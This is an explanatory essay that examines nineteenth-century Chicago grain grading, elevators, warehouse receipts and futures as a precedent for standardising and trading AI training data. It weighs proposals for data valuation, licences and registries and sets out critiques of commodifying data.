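# Grain grades, warehouse receipts and futures contracts as precedents for standardising data assets

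## Why is the grain trade cited as a model for data?

In the 1850s and 1860s, Chicago's merchants began to sort wheat into grades, which are named quality classes with published limits, and to treat all wheat within a grade as equal. Until then, a buyer judged each farmer's lot by a sample and offered a price for that lot alone. The merchants also traded paper receipts for grain in storage and standard contracts for grain not yet delivered.

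Some writers on artificial intelligence cite this history as a precedent for data. AI companies train their models on text, images, recordings and records of human work, and they pay for more of this data as they exhaust the free material on the public internet. Datasets differ in almost every respect, so buyers and sellers mostly negotiate each deal from scratch. These writers reason that if merchants could make wheat from thousands of farms interchangeable, someone can do the same for datasets.

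*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) makes the comparison in a table of assets that were varied and hard to trade before they were standardised. A condensed version follows.

| Asset | What made it tradable | Who developed it | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company shares | Limited liability; standard shares with listing requirements | Railroad companies; New York Stock Exchange | 1850s–1860s | Liquid markets in company ownership |
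| Grain | Standard grading and storage contracts; warehouse receipts; futures | Chicago Board of Trade | 1848 | Steadier food supply; protection against harvest swings |
| Oil | Futures and benchmark prices | Joseph Leiter; Chicago Board of Trade; later the New York Mercantile Exchange and the exporters' group OPEC | 1870s–1900s | A resource with world prices |
| Data | "Emerging proposals" for standardised valuation, licensing and registries | "Being established" | 2020s onward | From by-product to recognised capital asset |

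The rows for shares, grain and oil record things that happened, but the row for data describes something people hope will happen, so it has no developer to name.

### One lot of wheat

The argument's terms come from commodity markets. Suppose a farmer in Illinois has 1,000 bushels of wheat to sell in September. If a Chicago merchant pays $1.00 a bushel (an invented price) and takes the wheat at once, that is a spot sale. If they instead agree in September on a price for wheat to be delivered in December, they have made a forward sale. A futures contract is a forward agreement for which an exchange has already fixed the quantity, grade, and delivery place and date, so traders agree only on the price and the number of contracts.

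Wheat is fungible, or interchangeable like dollars, when any 1,000 bushels of a given kind will settle a debt of 1,000 bushels. A farmer's lot, like a house, is not fungible as long as each buyer has to look at it before naming a price. Once an inspector has graded the wheat, people who have never seen it can bid. This makes it more liquid, meaning that its owner can more easily sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much.

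The merchant stores the wheat in an elevator, a mechanised warehouse that lifts loose grain into large bins shared by many owners. In return he gets a warehouse receipt, a document that entitles its holder to 1,000 bushels of that grade, though not to the farmer's original kernels. He plans to sell in May and worries that the price will drop before then, so he sells futures for 1,000 bushels at $1.05 a bushel, for delivery in May. By May wheat has fallen to 80 cents. He loses $200 on the grain but makes $250 by buying back the futures at 80 cents, which leaves him $50 ahead before storage costs. If wheat had risen to $1.30, he would have made $300 on the grain and lost $250 on the futures, ending with the same $50. A futures position like this, whose gain or loss offsets a price change in goods the trader owns or needs, is called a hedge.

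A futures contract needs grades to define the wheat being traded. A merchant can use the contract to hedge because the price of his own wheat moves with the contract price, as long as his wheat belongs to a grade the contract accepts.

### From varied goods to liquid markets

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite grain, oil and whole companies to answer the objection that data is too varied to be a tradable asset. They argue that these goods were varied too, but became measurable and easy to trade once people created standards, exchanges and methods of verification. People did this when the economic stakes rose, as railroads needed unprecedented amounts of capital and grain traders quarrelled constantly over quality. On this account, variety slows the formation of a market but cannot prevent it.

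*Minding the Data Quality Gap*, an essay on the training-data business by a writer who once worked at a hedge fund, adds detail on how the grain trade outgrew informal checks. Local traders relied on inspection and personal trust, which could not keep up once railroads multiplied the volume of wheat. The essay places today's data market at that early stage of private spot deals. Human reviewers check samples one at a time, first for the seller and then for the buyer, because neither side trusts the other to catch every fault. A full round from specification to feedback can take months.

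Grading never made wheat uniform, which strengthens the case for using the grain trade as a model for data. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) makes this point about corn while proposing grades for AI inference (running a trained model to produce answers). The grade certifies quality, and traders handle storage, delivery point and timing as separate terms. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), also about inference, notes that crude oil futures work even though oils from different origins vary in quality. A market needs traders to agree on which differences to ignore, which is much easier than making the goods identical.

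Grain is a fair counterexample to the claim that nobody can standardise a varied good, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. The table gives less support than it seems to for the idea that data will follow, because it contains only successes. Paintings and racehorses are also varied and valuable, and people still sell them one at a time. "Economic pressure" is also hard to test as a cause, because if a good never acquired standards, one can always say afterwards that the pressure was too weak.

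Pressure is not enough to produce a standard, either. Someone has to gain from writing one, and *Minding the Data Quality Gap* doubts that the largest traders do. AI laboratories regard their data evaluation methods as a competitive advantage. Data vendors prefer to present their product as bespoke, because a common measure would make rivals easy to compare and reduce margins. The essay proposes a neutral third party whose business depends on the credibility of its measurements.

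Oderinwale and Kazlauskas are more guarded in their text than in their table. They name two barriers that keep data from following the path other assets took. The first is that a buyer cannot judge data without seeing it, and seeing it may allow copying. The second is that no inspection can settle whether the seller had the right to sell. They close by claiming that grain, oil and share markets required measurement standards and exchange institutions, and that data markets need something analogous. This claim leaves open whether building those institutions would be enough.

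### The three proposals

A data asset is a dataset, or a right to use one, that its holder treats as something to value, license, pledge or sell. A newspaper's archive or a hospital's collection of anonymised scans can be a data asset. A sale usually transfers a right to use the dataset rather than the dataset itself, since the seller keeps a copy.

Valuation means a repeatable method for assigning a monetary value to a data asset. An appraiser might start from what the data cost to collect, the price of similar data, the income it should bring in, or how much a model improves after training on it. In the grain comparison, valuation serves part of the purpose of grading, though a grade describes quality and the market sets the price.

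A standard licence is a set of ready-made terms stating who may use the data, for what purpose, for how long, and whether they may train a model on it or pass it on. The parties would then have little to settle except the price. In *The world is drowning in data*, a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, Zabelin and Yuyama take the idea from stock exchanges. They point out that without exchanges, every investment in a company would need its own complex contract, and that the standard share certificate removed this need. They want a tradable "data certificate" to do the same for rights of access. They concede that sellers keep their data after a sale, unlike their shares, and that nobody had yet developed models for assessing data's fundamental value.

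A registry is a shared record of which datasets or works exist, who holds rights in them and on what terms. It may also record their provenance, meaning where the data came from and who has handled it. The closest equivalent in the grain trade is the system of warehouse receipts, which let a stranger know what grain a receipt could be exchanged for. Existing registries have narrower aims. The Open Data Institute points to Spawning's Do Not Train Registry, which logs rights holders' preferences for more than 1.5 billion works so that AI developers can respect them. It does not give anyone a title to trade.

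### Who has a stake in the comparison

*The Economics of AI Training Data* lists both its authors as affiliated with Open Data Labs, a company with a commercial interest in data markets. Vana, a network through which people let apps and AI developers use their personal data, says the company is its core contributor and builds products that run on it, and lists Kazlauskas as the company's co-founder and chief executive. Reading a person's data on the network incurs a fee, payable in Vana's own crypto token or in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to an ordinary currency. According to Winn's MIT News article, *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, the network had more than a million users by the spring of 2025, and over 140,000 of them had pooled their Reddit data to train a single model.

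The paper's thesis is close to the company's business plan. Vana's *VRC-20* (2025), published seven months before the paper, introduced a standard for tradable tokens tied to data, on the ground that markets need liquidity, price discovery and standards. This is a reason to check the history carefully, though it does not make the historical argument wrong.

The comparison with grain is easy to misapply to data tokens. Vana describes its pools of contributed data as "mapping non fungible data to a fungible data token". The tokens of one pool are interchangeable, but the data behind them is as varied as before, and each pool applies its own measure of what a contribution is worth. Receipts for No. 2 spring wheat were interchangeable because the wheat behind them was, within the limits of the grade, and achieving that was harder than issuing uniform receipts.

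### Should data be a commodity at all?

Some critics deny that data is a commodity, and others object to making it one. VentureBeat's *Massive data sets are not a commodity for AI* argues that accurate training data is far from being a commodity, which trades openly at a market price, earns low margins and has common standards that make one unit easy to exchange for another. That description is hard to dispute, but wheat also lacked common standards when it was sold by sample, so a supporter of the grain precedent can reply that data is not a commodity yet.

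The moral objection is less likely to fade with time. The Jain Family Institute's 2022 report, *Data Commodification*, defines commodities as goods intended principally for exchange, and treats being a commodity as a phase that a thing can enter under some conditions and not others. Most societies, for example, let people sell their labour, within limits, but forbid the sale of persons. For data, according to the report, nobody has yet settled the conditions. The report finds real promise in a market, since much data lies unused and small holders, including individuals, might get paid. It also warns that trade could entrench the companies that already hold the most data, that privacy could become something only the rich can afford, and that individual ownership is a poor fit for genetic data, which also concerns a person's relatives. In a foreword, Jerome Hodges, the institute's chief research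 officer, warns that people who discuss data in market terms tacitly assume it is a thing to own and trade, and so skip the question of whether it should be.

Maximilian Jung rejects the premise in the Transnational Institute's *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud* (2023). Jung draws on Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who called land, labour and money fictitious commodities because nobody produces them to sell. Jung argues that data is recorded human experience and social relations, "brought to the market, yet not produced for sale", and that turning it into a commodity takes political intervention and violence. If Jung is right, the grain precedent fails at its first step, because the farmers who shipped wheat to Chicago had grown it to sell. The objection is strongest for messages, browsing histories and health records. It is much weaker for the growing trade in commissioned data,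 in which AI companies pay experts to write new training material, because that material is produced for sale.

In *EU Data Legislation and Data Commodification*, Ducuing (2025) places data arrangements on a spectrum from complete commodification to complete non-commodification, and asks what the commodity is in each, who the actors are, and which framework and values apply. Spawning's register of refusals and Vana's tradable tokens would presumably be far apart on this spectrum, though both could be called "data infrastructure".

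### 1848, 1857 or later

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue from history, but the grain row of their table gives little of it. They date the whole Chicago system to 1848, the year merchants founded the Board of Trade, and name the Board as its developer. *Minding the Data Quality Gap* dates the first standard wheat grades to 1857. In the text beside their table, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas instead credit grading by the US Department of Agriculture, which Congress did not create until 1862 and did not put in charge of grain standards until 1916. Their only citation for the grain story is a department page on state agricultural trade. The oil row, oddly, names Joseph Leiter, a speculator famous for trying to corner Chicago wheat in 1897 and 1898 by buying up both the grain and the contracts for its delivery.

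These errors matter because the lesson for data depends on who standardised the grain trade and when. Someone who believes a federal department did it will look to legislators to standardise datasets, while someone who credits the merchants will look to an industry association. If grades, receipts and futures all arrived together in 1848, founding an exchange might seem to be most of the job. If they came years apart, anyone following the precedent would need to know which came first and what each required before it would work.

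## How did Chicago make one farmer's wheat interchangeable with another's?

The Chicago Board of Trade began sorting wheat into classes eight years after it was founded. For much of that time, the city's merchants had little use for classes because wheat was still shipped in a way that kept each farmer's crop separate. Railroads and steam power then brought a much cheaper way to move grain, which required mixing different farmers' crops.

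### Wheat in sacks

In the 1840s farmers and country storekeepers shipped grain in sacks, and nobody mixed the contents on the way to the mill. The historian Cronon observes in *Nature's Metropolis* that a family who sent wheat from Illinois to New York could have recovered the same wheat from a Manhattan warehouse weeks later, still in its original sacks. Buyers priced each lot by how plump, clean and pure its sample was.

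The shipper owned the wheat until the final sale, so he bore the loss if the boat sank, the sacks got wet or the price collapsed on the way. A commission merchant in Chicago or St. Louis arranged transport and looked for a buyer, usually for a fee of 2.5 per cent, but did not buy the grain himself. John Burrows, a merchant from Davenport, Iowa, faced such a price collapse when he shipped a boatload of potatoes in 1844. He turned down 50 cents a bushel at the mouth of the Illinois River because he had heard that potatoes were selling for $2.00 in New Orleans. Other merchants had heard the same, and when he arrived, six weeks after setting out, he sold his 2,500 bushels for eight cents each, which covered only the cost of preparing and delivering them.

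A merchant could sell wheat before it arrived by sending a small sample ahead by express. Hansen argues in *Middlemen in the Market for Grain* that this worked only for sellers with a good reputation, because a dishonest seller could easily hide poor wheat among many sacks, and disputes over samples were frequent and could be costly. Buyers therefore relied on middlemen they had dealt with many times. To keep that trust, a country middleman served a small circle of clients as shopkeeper, lender and selling agent at once, which limited how much grain he could handle.

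### Railroads and elevators

Railroads delivered wheat in carloads of about 325 bushels. In 1854 St. Louis handled 2.1 million bushels of wheat, spread among hundreds of boats along its riverfront. Chicago handled 3.0 million, and well over a million of those arrived on a single railroad, the Galena and Chicago Union. Its managers had invested heavily in cars and sidings, so they wanted each car emptied and back in service faster than men carrying sacks could manage.

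Joseph Dart, a warehouseman in Buffalo, introduced the steam-powered grain elevator in 1842, and Robert Bristol built Chicago's first in 1848. A moving belt of buckets carried loose grain to the top of the building, where workers weighed it and sent it down a chute into one of many tall bins. To load a ship, they opened the bottom of a bin and let the grain pour out. A large elevator could move 24,000 bushels an hour, or a 10,000-bushel cargo in 25 minutes. One newspaper writer claimed that moving the same cargo at St. Louis took two or three hundred labourers and mules a couple of days. Cronon warns that the writer was promoting Chicago and despised the Irish and black labourers he described, but agrees that the work was slow.

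Moving a bushel from railroad car to ship cost half a cent in Chicago. At St. Louis the extra handling added six to eight cents a bushel, and each sack cost another two to four cents. Shippers through Chicago kept only part of the difference, because elevators in the 1860s typically charged them two cents a bushel to receive the grain, store it for twenty days and load it. That was still a third or less of what the extra handling alone cost at St. Louis.

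Investors in St. Louis had reasons not to build grain elevators like Chicago's. No single carrier on the river could promise an elevator a steady flow of grain. The Mississippi also rose and fell by more than forty feet in extreme seasons, so an elevator safe from the spring floods would have been too far from the boats for the rest of the year. The city had no working elevator until after the Civil War.

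Storing wheat loose made it hard to keep each owner's grain separate. In 1856 the Chicago and Rock Island Railroad's largest elevator held 700,000 bushels in ninety bins, or nearly 7,800 bushels a bin. Keeping one carload apart would have left a bin about 96 per cent empty. Operators wanted to mix many owners' wheat in the same bin, but then nobody could get his own wheat back. An owner could safely agree only if he could count on getting out wheat as good as he had put in.

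### From a bushel to a grade

Merchants founded the Board of Trade in March 1848, with 82 members from many lines of business. It began by passing resolutions on canal tolls, telegraph services and harbour improvements. It could make rules only for its own members, and its heaviest penalty was expulsion, which few would have feared while membership brought so few benefits. Although the officers offered free refreshments, over nine days in July 1851 only one member came to trade on four days and nobody came on four others.

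European demand during the Crimean War rescued the Chicago Board of Trade. The city's grain shipments more than tripled between 1853 and 1856, to 21 million bushels, and merchants found it easier to deal with each other in one room. By 1856 the Board had stopped serving cheese, crackers and ale to attract merchants, and soon a doorkeeper was checking membership cards. Because a merchant who lost his card would lose access to the market, the Board could now make rules for the city's grain trade, a power it had lacked in 1848.

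The Board had started with the bushel, which merchants traditionally measured by volume. Elevator workers instead weighed grain as it moved through the building. From 1854 the Board pressed the city's merchants to define the bushel by weight. Nobody disputed the need for a standard, but some members wanted a bushel of shelled corn to weigh 56 pounds and others 60. Merchants used both weights for several years, with separate prices for each, until the 60-pound bushel became the standard.

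In 1856 the Board named three classes of wheat (white winter, red winter and spring) and set a quality standard for each. An elevator operator could then pour two farmers' spring wheat into one bin and give each farmer a warehouse receipt for spring wheat rather than for the particular grain they delivered.

Historians differ on who came up with grading. Cronon credits the Board, while Pinzur (2021), in *Infrastructure, ontology and meaning*, writes that warehouse owners introduced it to make full use of their storage. Both may be right, because at first each elevator applied the Board's classes more or less by its own rules. Pirrong (1995), in *The Efficient Scope of Private Transactions-Cost-Reducing Institutions*, explains that the elevators graded erratically and by different systems, so wheat from one was an imperfect substitute for wheat from another. A buyer had to know which elevator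 the wheat came from, and had fewer sellers to choose among. Today's trade in training data, in which each AI laboratory guards its own evaluation methods, looks more like Chicago at this stage than Chicago a few years later.

### Why clean wheat did not pay

The early system also gave farmers no reason to send good wheat. In 1852 a correspondent of the *Prairie Farmer*, a Chicago farming paper, described four farmers who brought wheat to the city. One brought sprouted wheat, one brought dirty wheat, one had deliberately mixed good wheat with dirt and chaff, and one brought clean, top-quality wheat. All four received between 47 and 50 cents a bushel, because the elevator operators had no reliable way to tell the lots apart and store them separately.

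The depression that began in 1857 made this worse. The price of spring wheat fell by more than half between the start of 1856 and the end of 1857, and farmers cleaned their wheat less carefully or added oats, rye and chaff to make it heavier. A committee of the Board reported in 1858 that farmers commonly sent damp and dirty grain, expecting it to fetch about as much as clean grain.

Eastern buyers therefore paid less for Chicago wheat. In New York, "Milwaukee Club", the best wheat from Wisconsin, brought five to eight cents a bushel more than "Chicago Spring". Some Chicago merchants responded by selling their wheat under the Milwaukee name, which was evidently easy to do when nobody inspected it. According to one newspaper report, western merchants appeared to be selling New York four times as much Milwaukee Club as Wisconsin had grown.

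The Board responded in 1857 by replacing the single class of spring wheat with three grades based on quality, called Club Spring, No. 1 spring and No. 2 spring. In 1858 it added a fourth, Rejected, for poor wheat, including much that merchants had until then passed off as standard. By 1860 there were ten grades of wheat, and simpler scales for corn, oats, rye and barley. Some definitions still left much to judgement. No. 1 white winter wheat had to "be plump, well cleaned and free from other grains", while No. 2 was sound but not clean enough for No. 1.

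Someone had to apply these definitions the same way at every elevator. In 1857 the Board resolved to appoint a grain inspector for the whole city, but it struggled to run the system with its existing powers and asked the Illinois legislature for more. The charter of 1859 let it hire inspectors and measurers whose decisions on quality legally bound its members. The charter also let a Board committee settle contract disputes between members, and the committee's ruling had the same force "as if it were a judgment rendered in the Circuit Court". New members swore an oath to obey the rules.

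The Board briefly tried working with the elevators' own inspectors, without success. In 1860 it ordered the chief inspector to hire and train his own assistants. For a standard fee, these assistants examined shipments and certified the grade of any elevator receipt traded on the Board's floor. The elevator operators agreed, without much enthusiasm, to let them check the bins.

Chicago's merchants wrote the grain grades and paid for the inspections. The federal department that some accounts credit with standardising the trade had no part in it. But the merchants' rules held partly because the state legislature had given them the force of law, more than a decade before Illinois took over inspection itself.

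### One ounce at the boundary

In 1860 the Board set weight limits for spring wheat. No. 1 had to weigh more than 59 pounds a bushel and No. 2 between 56 and 59 pounds, and anything lighter was Rejected. These limits make sense only for a bushel of fixed volume, whose weight depended on the wheat's density. The Board's new weight-based bushel instead measured how much wheat a merchant was buying.

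Suppose a family had 500 bushels to sell when No. 2 wheat stood at $1.00. If their wheat weighed an ounce under 56 pounds a bushel, a shortfall of about one part in 900, it was graded Rejected and might sell for at least ten cents a bushel less. The family would then lose at least $50, a tenth of what the crop would have earned as No. 2.

English evidence gives some idea of what the ounce was worth. *Variations in the price and quality of English grain, 1750-1914* (Brunt and Cannon, 2015) reports testimony to a parliamentary committee in 1834 which implies that a bushel weighing 10 per cent more sold for about 15 per cent more. At that rate, an ounce a bushel would have changed the value of the $500 crop by less than a dollar, and the other $49 came from where the Board had set the boundary between grades.

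A price difference between grades gave farmers a reason to clean their wheat. In a hypothetical lot of 500 bushels by weight, 25 are dirt and chaff. If all wheat sells for $1.00 a bushel, the farmer gets $500 for the lot dirty and $475 clean, so cleaning costs him $25 besides the work. If dirty wheat is instead graded Rejected and sells for 90 cents, while clean wheat is graded No. 2 and still sells for $1.00, he gets $450 for the lot dirty and $475 clean, so he gains $25 by cleaning it, before counting the work.

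This incentive worked only near a grade boundary. Wheat weighing 58 pounds earned no more than wheat weighing 56, so a farmer in the middle of a grade gained nothing by improving his crop a little. Elevator owners later made money from the same flaw by mixing better wheat with worse.

### Interchangeable by agreement

The Board conceded that grading could not do "even and exact justice" to every carload, and that a very good and a very poor carload of the same grade might differ in real value by several cents a bushel. Cronon calls the uniformity of a grade a necessary fiction.

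Velkar (2010), in *'Deep' Integration of 19th Century Grain Markets*, reaches a similar view from the British side of the trade. Velkar argues that merchants had to make wheat easy to describe, through negotiation and institutions such as commodity exchanges. This differs from the economist Alfred Marshall's explanation that wheat was traded over long distances because it is easy to describe exactly. The number of kinds of wheat on sale in Britain rose from 16 to 65 between about 1850 and 1880, even as grading spread.

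Chicago's elevators had accurate scales and everyone wanted a standard bushel of corn, but the merchants still had to choose between 56 pounds and 60. Their quarrel fits well with Velkar's argument in *Markets and Measurements in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that the science of measurement and economic advantage were not enough to make measurements reliable, and that local practices shaped whether people trusted them.

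The sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric" and treat it as a form of power. In Chicago the Board, a private association of merchants, held this power. Farmers had no vote on whether the line should fall at 56 pounds or 55. They did have some protection, because most members of the Board both bought and sold grain, so the Board as a whole had little to gain from grading too harshly or too leniently.

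*The social structure of liquidity* (Carruthers and Stinchcombe, 1999) applies the idea to markets. *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) summarises its argument as being that a liquid market presupposes agreement that its goods are standard and homogeneous. People can reach that agreement in several ways, including standardised manufacture, the grading of natural products, and law. Company shares rely on law. One ordinary share equals another because the company's rules make it so, and nobody has to inspect it. The table in *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists shares and grain together as though they were the same kind of precedent. Lawyers could probably make data licences as uniform as shares, but the datasets behind the licences would still differ as much as railcars of wheat.

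Merchants had to agree on where to draw the lines between grades, but the grades reflected real differences in quality. Brunt and Cannon find that heavier wheat was better wheat. In a set of 13 samples from 1841, a bushel 1 per cent heavier gave about 1.4 per cent more flour, because it held more grain and a larger share of that grain was usable. American buyers later in the century also paid more for higher grades, with No. 2 wheat selling at about 5 per cent less than No. 1 and 12 per cent more than No. 3. The merchants had picked a property that was easy to measure and that buyers already cared about. Anyone who wants to grade another varied good needs a similar measurement and agreement on where to draw the lines.

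The timing of grading also mattered. In *Making the grade* (2016), Pinzur compares Chicago with New Orleans, where cotton traders graded bales only when they changed hands. A bale kept its identity in the warehouse, and its receipt referred to that particular bale. Chicago's inspectors graded wheat as it went into storage. Once the wheat was in the bin, there was no separate lot left to examine, so traders had to rely on the grade. According to Pinzur, such differences in practice gave two formally similar grading systems quite different effects on their markets.

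### Was grading necessary?

The political scientist James Scott, quoted in Farrell's *Scott versus Hayek* (2010), concludes from Cronon's chapter on grain that large-scale trade in any commodity requires "a certain level of standardization". This is plausible, but the level can be quite low. Pirrong describes the Liverpool Cotton Association, whose members traded cotton across oceans without making it interchangeable. A buyer who thought his cotton was worse than the contract promised could ask the association to appoint expert arbitrators, who inspected it and set a price adjustment.

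The corn exchanges of London and Liverpool each had at least 64 standard contracts, which varied with the grain's origin. Grain from Illinois sold on its American inspection certificate, which was final as to quality. Russian grain sold by sample. For grain from Argentina or Australia, the exchange collected samples from arriving shipments and used the average as its standard. All of these trades were large, but only some depended on numbered grades. A shared contract and a trusted way of settling disputes could support a large trade in goods that still differed.

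Chicago's merchants needed more than this because their wheat was going into shared bins, not because of futures, which came later. Pirrong stresses that the Board's members meant the grades to improve the cash trade, in which people bought and sold actual wheat. He dates true futures trading to some time after 1862, at least five years after the citywide grades, and the Board adopted its first formal rules for futures only in 1865. Merchants had been making private forward sales, known as to-arrive contracts, since the 1840s, but these were looser than futures.

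Grades changed the cash trade a good deal even without futures. Hansen describes how, once quality was certified, a middleman's reputation mattered less and his price mattered more, and farmers could compare offers with their neighbours. A London corn dealer had foreseen a similar effect when the parliamentary committee of 1834 considered adding weight to the volume measure. He complained that skill would become worthless and that "anyone might buy corn as well as ourselves". Other grain ports found grades useful enough to adopt their own, Milwaukee in 1858 and Toledo in 1863.

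## What did a warehouse receipt add?

Once an elevator operator had poured a farmer's wheat into a shared bin, the farmer needed proof that he still owned wheat there. A warehouse receipt gave him that proof, and he could also sell the receipt or borrow against it. The receipt also raised a legal problem, because nobody could tell which wheat was his.

### One carload through the elevator

Suppose a country dealer sends a carload of 325 bushels of spring wheat to a Chicago merchant in September. An inspector grades it No. 2, and the elevator's workers weigh it and drop it into a bin with other people's No. 2 spring wheat. The operator gives the merchant a receipt for 325 bushels of that grade.

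The merchant sells the receipt on the floor of the Board of Trade, signs the back and hands it over. The buyer, a speculator, sells it in November to a second speculator, who sells it in March to a shipper. To avoid tying up his cash until the lake opens to navigation, the shipper pledges the receipt to a bank for a loan. In May he repays the bank, takes the receipt to the elevator and pays any storage charges due. The operator cancels the receipt and loads 325 bushels of No. 2 spring wheat into the shipper's vessel. The wheat probably comes from farms the first dealer has never heard of.

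The wheat has been sold three times since September but has moved only into the bin and out of it. Cronon notes that traders could repeat such sales dozens of times without moving the grain. They could do this because so much grain passed through Chicago that a receipt holder could almost always find wheat of his grade when he wanted it.

### Whose wheat was it?

Under the older law, a warehouse owner was a bailee, someone who holds goods for their owner and must give the same goods back. If he was free to return something else of equal value, the law treated him as having bought the goods and owing payment for them. The Illinois Supreme Court applied this rule in *Lonergan v. Stewart* (1870), holding that the depositor had sold the grain because the warehouse was to pay for it at the market price on a day the depositor chose.

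A shared bin fitted neither description, because the operator could not return the same kernels and the farmer had not meant to sell them. Whether the farmer had sold his wheat or still owned it mattered if the elevator burned down or the operator went bankrupt. If he had sold it, the operator bore the loss from a fire, but in a bankruptcy the farmer was one more unpaid creditor. If he still owned it, he bore the loss from a fire, but in a bankruptcy he could take his wheat back before the creditors divided what was left.

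Courts solved the problem by treating the depositors as joint owners of everything in the bin. Ohio's judges described this idea as early as 1853, in *Chase v. Washburn*. They held that a warehouse free to ship wheat on its own account became the wheat's owner and bore the risk of accidents. But they added, in a passage an Ohio court later quoted in *Odell v. Leyda* (1889), that owners who merely agree to have their wheat mixed each own a share of the common stock. The warehouse gains no more control over the wheat than if it had kept each lot apart.

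Chapman applied the idea to a Massachusetts grain elevator in *Cushing v. Breed* in 1867. Each depositor owned a share of the grain in proportion to what he had put in, and he could sell some or all of his share without anyone measuring out the grain. The sale was complete once the elevator accepted the seller's order and gave the buyer a receipt. The buyers had left their grain in the elevator, where a fire damaged it. Chapman ruled that they already owned the grain, so they had to bear the loss and still pay the seller.

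In *Sexton v. Graham* (1880), Iowa's chief justice, Adams, considered whether a warehouse receipt remained valid as grain moved in and out of the elevator. The elevator's owner, Graham, had absconded about six months after issuing the receipt. The elevator held some 55,000 bushels when he issued it. Another 150,000 had passed through since, and workers had emptied and refilled the bins two or three times to keep the grain from heating. A rival claimant argued that the receipt was void because little or none of the original wheat remained. Adams answered that, on this theory, a receipt would become worthless when the last original kernel left the building, and no holder could find out when that was.

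Adams held instead that a receipt gives its holder a share in a changing mass of grain. Suppose a farmer has a receipt for 1,000 of the 10,000 bushels in an elevator, which is a tenth. If other owners withdraw 5,000 bushels, he owns a fifth of the remaining 5,000. If new depositors then bring in 15,000, he owns a twentieth of 20,000. His fraction changes, but it comes to 1,000 bushels each time. If someone steals some of the grain, all the holders lose in proportion to their shares.

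An 1871 Illinois statute provided for shared grain storage. An owner who wanted his own wheat back could still ask for a separate bin, and the receipt then had to give the bin's number. In the Illinois Supreme Court case *Hannah v. People ex rel. Attorney General* (1902), the state's lawyers called the statute "a new departure" and argued that without it, depositors in Illinois would have lost ownership of mixed grain. This argument served their case because they wanted the court to treat the elevators as creations of the state. The Ohio and Massachusetts decisions suggest that judges could have let depositors keep ownership under ordinary property law.

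### How far was an elevator like a bank?

Cronon compares the elevator to a bank that paid no interest. A farmer deposited wheat as he might deposit gold, and his receipt circulated like a banknote as long as people trusted they could redeem it. American Heritage (1964) likewise reports that traders regarded receipts as stable tokens of value, like bank bills.

The rival claimant in Iowa made the same comparison with a bank in court, and Adams rejected it. A bank makes money by lending out most of its deposits, and its customers know this when they hand over their money. An elevator operator made his money from storage fees and had no right to use the grain, so if he shipped out most of his depositors' wheat on his own account, he was stealing it.

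*Warehouse Banking* (Donaldson, Piacentino and Thakor, 2015) builds a theory of banking on this difference and traces banks back to warehouses. In its model, a warehouse that issues receipts only for goods it holds is not yet a bank and adds no liquidity to the economy as a whole. It becomes a bank and adds liquidity when it starts making loans in "fake" receipts, which look like the real ones but have no deposits behind them. The Mises Institute's *Deposit Banking* treats the same practice as fraud. It criticises modern banks, which hold only a fraction of their deposits in reserve, by comparing them to a grain elevator owner who lends false receipts to Chicago speculators. The courts and legislators who dealt with grain wanted every receipt to have grain behind it.

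### Borrowing against wheat in a bin

A merchant who bought wheat in the autumn might not be paid for it until spring. Warehouse receipts let him raise money in the meantime. Santos (2018), in *Grain Traitors*, describes how this worked early in the nineteenth century. An eastern miller who needed grain arranged a line of credit with a merchant, using drafts (written orders to pay) that ran for 60 or 90 days. A commission agent in the West attached warehouse receipts to these drafts and exchanged them at a discount for banknotes at a local bank. He used the notes to pay the grain dealer part of the wheat's value, and paid the rest after the wheat sold in the East.

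Grading and the shared bins made receipts better collateral for loans, because a banker could value one from the day's price for No. 2 wheat without sending anyone to look at the grain. Cronon adds that farmers and shippers could now borrow directly from banks instead of depending on commission merchants for credit.

Suppose a merchant spends his $5,000 on 5,000 bushels at $1.00 each. If a bank lends him 80 per cent (an invented figure) of their value against the receipt, he can buy another 4,000 bushels and then borrow against those. If the price falls below 80 cents, the wheat is worth less than the loan. Receipts did not remove this risk, and Santos notes that country banks often refused to take the drafts at all during a credit crisis.

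Holding the receipt also protected the lender. In the Iowa case, the Citizens' National Bank of Davenport held the receipt as security for a $10,000 loan. Graham testified that he had bought and paid for the wheat it covered. Adams did not believe him, partly because Graham knew of the loan, and the depositors could not have given him good title to wheat they had already pledged.

Wheat is also perishable, unlike gold, so a banker who lent against it for six months relied on the warehouse operator to keep it cool and dry. In *Storage Matters*, a history of twentieth-century American grain storage, Martin (2016) lists bins, dryers and fumigants, along with documents and regulations, among the things that make grain usable as collateral.

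### Receipts with no grain behind them

Because holders rarely redeemed their receipts at once, an operator could issue a few for grain that did not exist. In Cronon's example, speculators have cornered the market by holding most of the wheat, and traders who have promised to deliver some are desperate to find it. An elevator operator sells them false receipts for 10,000 bushels at $2.20 a bushel, the price on the last day of a corner in June 1868, and takes in $22,000. After the corner ends and the price falls by 40 cents, he buys the receipts back for $18,000, keeping $4,000.

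The size of the fall is realistic, since wheat dropped 35 cents within ten minutes as the 1868 corner ended. The operator runs little risk in the meantime. If someone presents a false receipt, the operator can hand over another depositor's wheat, and he is caught only if so many holders come at once that the bins run out. The loss falls on whoever held the receipts while the price dropped, probably the people running the corner, who had to accept them as delivery. Cronon believes such frauds were fairly common in the late 1860s, but a successful one left no shortage to find.

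When an operator did not buy back his receipts, the depositors bore the loss. In *Rahilly v. Wilson*, Nelson dealt with a case of this kind in Minnesota in 1872. The warehouse firm of Atkinson & Kellogg went bankrupt with 21,500 bushels of wheat in store, while farmers held receipts for about 35,000. The firm had also issued receipts for another 12,000 bushels as security for a $10,000 debt to its bankers, and a bank in St. Paul ended up holding them.

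If all 47,000 bushels of receipts had counted equally, each holder would have recovered about 46 bushels in every 100. Nelson disallowed the bank's receipts because the firm's bankers had obtained them to get ahead of its other creditors, and the St. Paul bank had known enough to be suspicious. Excluding those receipts, which covered 12,000 bushels, raised the farmers' share to about 61 in every 100, before some smaller adjustments. The firm had bought 18,000 of the bushels in store only days before it failed, but Nelson held that the farmers owned these too, because the firm had mixed them with the farmers' grain. A higher court upheld his decision only in part.

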